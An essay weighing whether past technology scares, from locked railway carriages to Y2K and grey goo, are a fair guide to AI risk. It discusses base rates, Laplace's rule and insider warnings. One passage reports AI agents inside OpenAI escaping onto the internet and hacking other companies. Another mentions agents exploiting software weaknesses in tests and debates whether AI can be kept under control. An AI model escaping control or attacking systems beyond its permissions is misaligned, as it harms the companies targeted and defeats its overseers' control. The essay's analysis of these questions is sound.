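Trains did hurt people, and some fears about them faded because people fixed the dangers behind them. On 8 May 1842, an axle broke on the leading engine of a crowded train returning to Paris from Versailles. The carriages ran into the wreck and caught fire. The railway had locked the passengers in, as was normal practice, and more than 50 died. French railways then stopped locking the doors.

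Brunel's Great Western Railway locked its passengers in too. A few weeks after the crash, the clergyman and wit Sydney Smith attacked the practice in letters to the *Morning Chronicle*. He thought the rule would change only after somebody important burned to death, and suggested a bishop. People feared being trapped in a burning train because the doors were locked, which modern passengers who find the fear absurd have never experienced.

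Lists of foolish fears sometimes include real problems. An article from the World Economic Forum (2016) lists the belief that the London Underground's sulphurous fumes were asphyxiating passengers alongside the belief that telephones caused deafness. "Asphyxiating" was probably too strong, but the air was foul until electric trains replaced the steam engines.

The alarm over electricity in New York ended similarly. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call it a "massive panic", and say that restricting electricity because of it would have done great damage, but that people soon saw the benefits. They leave out that the authorities acted. Electric wires had been killing people, so the city cut down unsafe lines and companies had to put their wires underground, and New Yorkers still got electricity.

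The best-known case of this sort is the millennium bug, or Y2K. To save space, many older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 looked the same as 1900. A program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65 instead of 35. People predicted plane crashes, power cuts and even accidental missile launches. Programmers spent years repairing old software, governments worked together through a United Nations centre, and very little went wrong on the day. Pitcher, who worked on the problem in Britain's Cabinet Office, lists it among the apocalyptic warnings that came to nothing. But he also says that nothing happened "because we were on top of it", so by his own account it was not a false alarm.

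Sceptics rightly point out that countries that spent far less on Y2K repairs also had few problems. Some of the money was probably wasted, and the worst predictions were probably never realistic. But the fault was real, and it did harm where people missed it. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

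Other predictions came true and people stopped minding. The composer John Philip Sousa asked in 1906 whether mothers who owned a phonograph would still sing their babies to sleep, or leave it to machinery. Plenty of parents now play recorded lullabies, though Feifer calls this sort of prediction laughably wrong. Feifer also cites a Princeton dean of the 1920s who complained that cars let young people go somewhere other than church on Sundays, unchaperoned, which they did. The essay *The Doomers Were Right* defends old pessimists by arguing that much of what they predicted happened. That is a fair defence of their forecasting, but most people today are happy with the result.

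Some fears were baseless, and often spread because somebody gained from them. Feifer mentions the American dairy industry, which vilified margarine in the 1870s because it was cheaper than butter. John Herapath, the editor who attacked tunnels while working for a line without any, would be another example. Andreessen similarly suspects that some company bosses support AI regulation because it would keep out smaller competitors.

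Both sides are confident, but hardly anyone has counted how many past warnings were false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner attempted it in a chapter for a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They examined 88 cases, mostly about health and the environment, that people had described as false alarms leading to needless regulation. They agreed with that description in only four cases: the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the fear of irradiated food, and the response to a blight of American maize.

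That is less than 5 per cent, but it doesn't mean the other 84 warnings were right. In some of those cases the danger was real, but in others scientists still disagreed about it or no government had regulated anything. Hansen and Tickner counted only cases where regulators had acted against a risk that didn't exist, so a scare that governments ignored could not count, however unfounded it was. Most of the scares about novels and bicycles would be excluded for that reason. The chapter does establish that people often call something a false alarm without checking. Alan Jacobs raises a related problem in his critical notes on Andreessen's essay, asking why the people who correctly predicted harm aren't in Pessimists Archive.

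### The cost of exaggerated fear

Defenders of the historical argument can concede much of this and still reply that too much fear also does harm. Their main example is nuclear power. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that the fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power stations and held back a cheap and plentiful source of energy for decades. They add that closing working reactors causes more deaths than it prevents.

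There is decent evidence for this. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors and replaced much of the lost electricity by burning coal and gas. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. No accident at a German reactor had ever killed close to that many people.

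Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also worry about the remedies that frightened people propose for AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as protection against dangerous technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety writer, has said that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks an international ban. A government with the power to enforce such measures everywhere could itself be a catastrophe.

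This argument is better than the one from history because it doesn't require the old fears to have been wrong. A government can pass a bad law in response to a real danger. But it works well for nuclear power because reactors had been running for decades, so economists could compare their accident record with the deaths caused by coal.

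## Whether past technology fears are a fair comparison for AI

Even if every past fear of a new technology had been a false alarm, that would matter for AI only if fears about AI are of the same kind. People who use the historical argument usually assume they are.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many reference classes, which can have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer pricing a policy for a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons could use death rates for 60-year-olds, for smokers or for marathon runners, and would arrive at a different price each time. The insurer can at least look for other customers who fit all three descriptions, but advanced AI will be invented only once.

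AI risk warnings belong to at least four classes of prediction. Grouping them with fears of consumer technologies such as the phonograph makes them look like probable nonsense, but hardly anyone thought the phonograph would kill people. Predictions of the end of the world have an even worse record, since every one whose date has passed was wrong, but many of them came from readers of scripture and had nothing to do with engineering. Expert warnings about hazardous technologies, such as Buckland's about Box Tunnel, have done much better. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and could confirm only four as false. A fourth class is forecasts about AI itself, which were much too optimistic in the 1960s and have recently been too cautious.

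So anyone can get a low or high base rate by choosing a reference class that gives it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, suggests making the choice less arbitrary by listing past claims that a technology would cause catastrophe. For each claim, researchers would note whether the warning came from the people building the technology and whether it could have survived scrutiny at the time. The author had asked several people in AI safety for such a list, and none of them knew of one.

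A commenter on the post suggests "grey goo" as the closest match to AI. This was the early-2000s fear that microscopic self-copying machines would escape and consume everything. In about 2005, one campaigning group expected the technology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. Some of the people who worried about grey goo now worry about AI. The grey goo fear came to nothing because the machines proved extraordinarily hard to build, and nobody has built one.

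### A worked example

Laplace's rule is a simple way to turn a record of past cases into a probability for the next one. It starts by treating every possible base rate as equally likely. If s out of n past warnings came true, the probability for the next is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

As an invented example, suppose someone collects thirty past warnings, all of them false alarms. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next warning a 1/32 chance of being true, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose the new warning is supported by evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the warning is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:31 to 10:31, which is a probability of 10/41, or about 24 per cent.

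Suppose someone rechecks the thirty cases and finds that four of the warnings were right. Y2K might be one, since programmers repaired a real fault.

| Warnings that were right | Starting probability | With the tenfold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 3% | 24% |
| 4 of 30 | 16% | 65% |

Moving four cases to the other column makes the starting probability five times as high. The strength of the evidence about AI matters even more, and no one can calculate it from the history of trains.

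Laplace's rule also assumes that the new case is interchangeable with the old ones, which is the point in dispute. The rule works badly for a danger that grows. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of an ageing president. People wrongly suspect dementia several times before he develops it, but the risk keeps rising as he ages. The essay's author admits to being lulled by these false alarms and thinks people are making the same mistake about AI.

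### How the cases were collected

The thirty cases are much weaker evidence if they come from a collection that includes only failed warnings. All thirty would be failures whether 1 per cent or 60 per cent of all warnings came true, so no number of such cases would reveal the base rate. Pessimists Archive has a milder form of this problem, because old fears that now look foolish make the best exhibits.

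The website *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists predictions that failed and predictions that are still open, but has no category for those that came true. Its earliest entry is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997. The prediction was wrong about the date, so it belongs in the archive, but if Simon and Newell had been warning of a disaster, people would have been glad of the warning even though the disaster came 29 years later than predicted.

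Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, which also makes the record of past fears misleading. Anyone who looks back over such predictions will find that they all failed, even if extinction had been quite likely.

This survival effect explains less than it may seem to. A disaster that killed a third of humanity would leave billions of survivors to record it. If technology had often come close to wiping people out, there should be records of disasters on that scale, and there are none.

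### The best case for the comparison

The simplest argument for the sceptics is that no technology has ever caused human extinction, and nor has anything else. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule puts the risk for the next century at about 1 in 3,000. That long record is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have been around the whole time, but for nearly all of it nobody had a technology that could have caused extinction. If we count only the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, the same rule gives 1 in 83 for the next year alone. Neither figure is a sensible estimate, and they differ so much because a short period without an extinction is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

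Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium makes the strongest historical case because it considers only popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation, leaving out fears about bicycles and phonographs. He dates the first such fear to the years after the First World War. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that air power would mean that in the next war "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people. Landau-Taylor points out that the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets, killed roughly the same share.

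After 1945 people feared nuclear blasts, then worldwide fallout from "cobalt bombs" that nobody built, then a nuclear winter. They also feared overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution and a planet too hot to live on. Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Others then go from saying it is possible to saying it will happen soon, without good grounds. Careful forecasters never commit to a date, so events can't prove them wrong, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years.

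This pattern is real, and the step from "possible" to "soon" is a good place to check any argument about AI. Still, some of Landau-Taylor's examples are not false alarms. He says that wealthy countries mandated cleaner industry in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, so those problems shrank because people acted. Nuclear weapons still exist, so the fear of nuclear war is not yet a failed prediction. Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that the pattern settles the matter, and says that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits.

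In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use history differently. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products, and slowly changing organisations around them. In a set of slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models as the invention and an AI code editor as the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone may have software made just for them.

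Each of these stages has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they had rearranged the building and the work around it, which took decades. This argument is better than an anecdote because it gives a reason to expect the future to resemble the past, and it holds whether or not anyone had foolish fears about trains. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that the argument also doesn't require AI research to stall, since the delays come from people and institutions.

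However, slow adoption is mainly a response to predictions about the economy. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case on safety is largely separate. They argue that people can keep AI under control by limiting what it can do, without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The history of factories has no bearing on whether they are right. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes both that adoption will be slow and that control will be easy.

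Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems right, because a slow change can still have unprecedented results.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves time to respond. Events in 2026 make that time harder to rely on. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. They campaign for the view that AI will kill everyone, but OpenAI itself acknowledged at least part of the story. One could call internal use a form of deployment, but then deployment can cause harm before farmers and hospitals adopt the technology.

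The two have since changed their position slightly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they say they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They report that in one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

### What is different about AI

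The response to fears about the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of how to answer an extinction warning. Physicists who considered whether the machine could make a dangerous black hole agreed that the fear was unfounded, and they relied on physical evidence rather than a comparison with past fears of trains. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. The Earth's survival might not be good evidence by itself, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. But cosmic rays also strike dense stars, which would have trapped any such black holes, and astronomers can see that those stars still exist.

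Experts have no such agreement about AI. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested 10 per cent as a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. Others think it is close to zero. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models a question from a survey of AI researchers, but the models were trained on what people have written, so their answers are not an independent check. The disagreement among experts doesn't show that the danger is real, but it does mean that nobody can dismiss it the way physicists dismissed the black hole.

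People who think AI is a special case often begin with how bad the outcome would be. A worse outcome doesn't make a warning more likely to be true, but it justifies tolerating more false alarms. According to *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, preventing the loss is worth up to ninety-nine false alarms. This reasoning works for villagers who have only a short walk to the field, but less well when the response is itself very burdensome or wouldn't prevent the loss.

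AI risk warnings also explain how the harm would happen. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that AI will not stop at human ability, that an AI far beyond it will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such an AI would be lethal. Critics can dispute any of these steps, and confidence in the conclusion depends heavily on confidence in each one. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 41 per cent.

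Having a mechanism does not by itself set the AI argument apart from past fears, because the suffocation warning has one too. But Edward Smith could test the warning on a train, while nobody could test the last step of the AI argument that way and report the result.

Researchers can test some of the earlier steps. Dawn Song, who works on AI research at Meta, cites two sets of tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines the limits of such evidence, distinguishing mechanisms that researchers have observed from plausible extrapolations and from outcomes that threaten humanity's existence. A test can show that a system is able to do something dangerous without showing that it would. The greatest uncertainty is how any of this would lead to permanent catastrophe. Even so, someone in the 1830s who doubted the suffocation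 warning faced no comparable evidence.

### Warnings from the people building it

Song's remark is one of the comments attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, when Stan reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later had 1,171. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They say there is "a real risk" that AI development will speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

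The statement doesn't mention extinction, so its 1,171 signatories shouldn't all be counted as predicting it. Some go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. The signatories also differ on which past technology AI resembles. One compares it with electricity and another with splitting the atom.

Some insiders have since been blunter. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen is unconvinced, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

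But AI developers may gain from the alarm. Warning that a product could end the world makes it seem very powerful, and frightened politicians may let the companies write their own rules. *Selling You The End Of The World*, an essay on Karl Bode's website, accuses AI executives of seeking both benefits. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that the industry's "prophets" present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. Lewis, in his CSIS commentary, also suspects a bid for attention.

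A company's warning is no evidence of danger if the company would issue it whether or not it believed it. Some executives may be giving warnings of this kind. But commercial motives are a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he gave up his job, and they only partly explain why hundreds of employees are asking for a way to slow down the work that pays them. Commercial scaremongers have usually attacked other people's products. In the 1880s, Thomas Edison campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse and told everyone that his own direct current was safe. AI developers are warning people about their own products. Their warnings deserve some weight, though less than the same warnings from people with nothing to gain.

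### The sentence as a claim of impossibility

The suffocation sentence is an odd choice for mocking people who think AI will become too powerful. Whoever wrote it was predicting that high-speed rail travel "is not possible" because the passengers would die. Arthur C. Clarke put his anonymous version in a chapter about experts who wrongly called things impossible, where it fits best. On that reading, the modern counterparts of the imaginary Lardner are people who keep claiming that AI will never be able to do certain things.

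In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world politics, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

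Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expects faster AI progress than most, had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Other assessments are less favourable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid AI progress and found that the measurable parts were arriving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five settled predictions. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by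 the end of 2025. However, the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, so they are a poor sample of what forecasters in general expected.

Todd's results weaken the comparison with grey goo, which was a false alarm because the technology never arrived. AI is arriving ahead of most forecasts. But Todd scored predictions about what AI can do, and people who predict that well do not always predict harm well. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts were eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Many people also expected AI to be manipulating elections by now, but according to the guide that had not happened.
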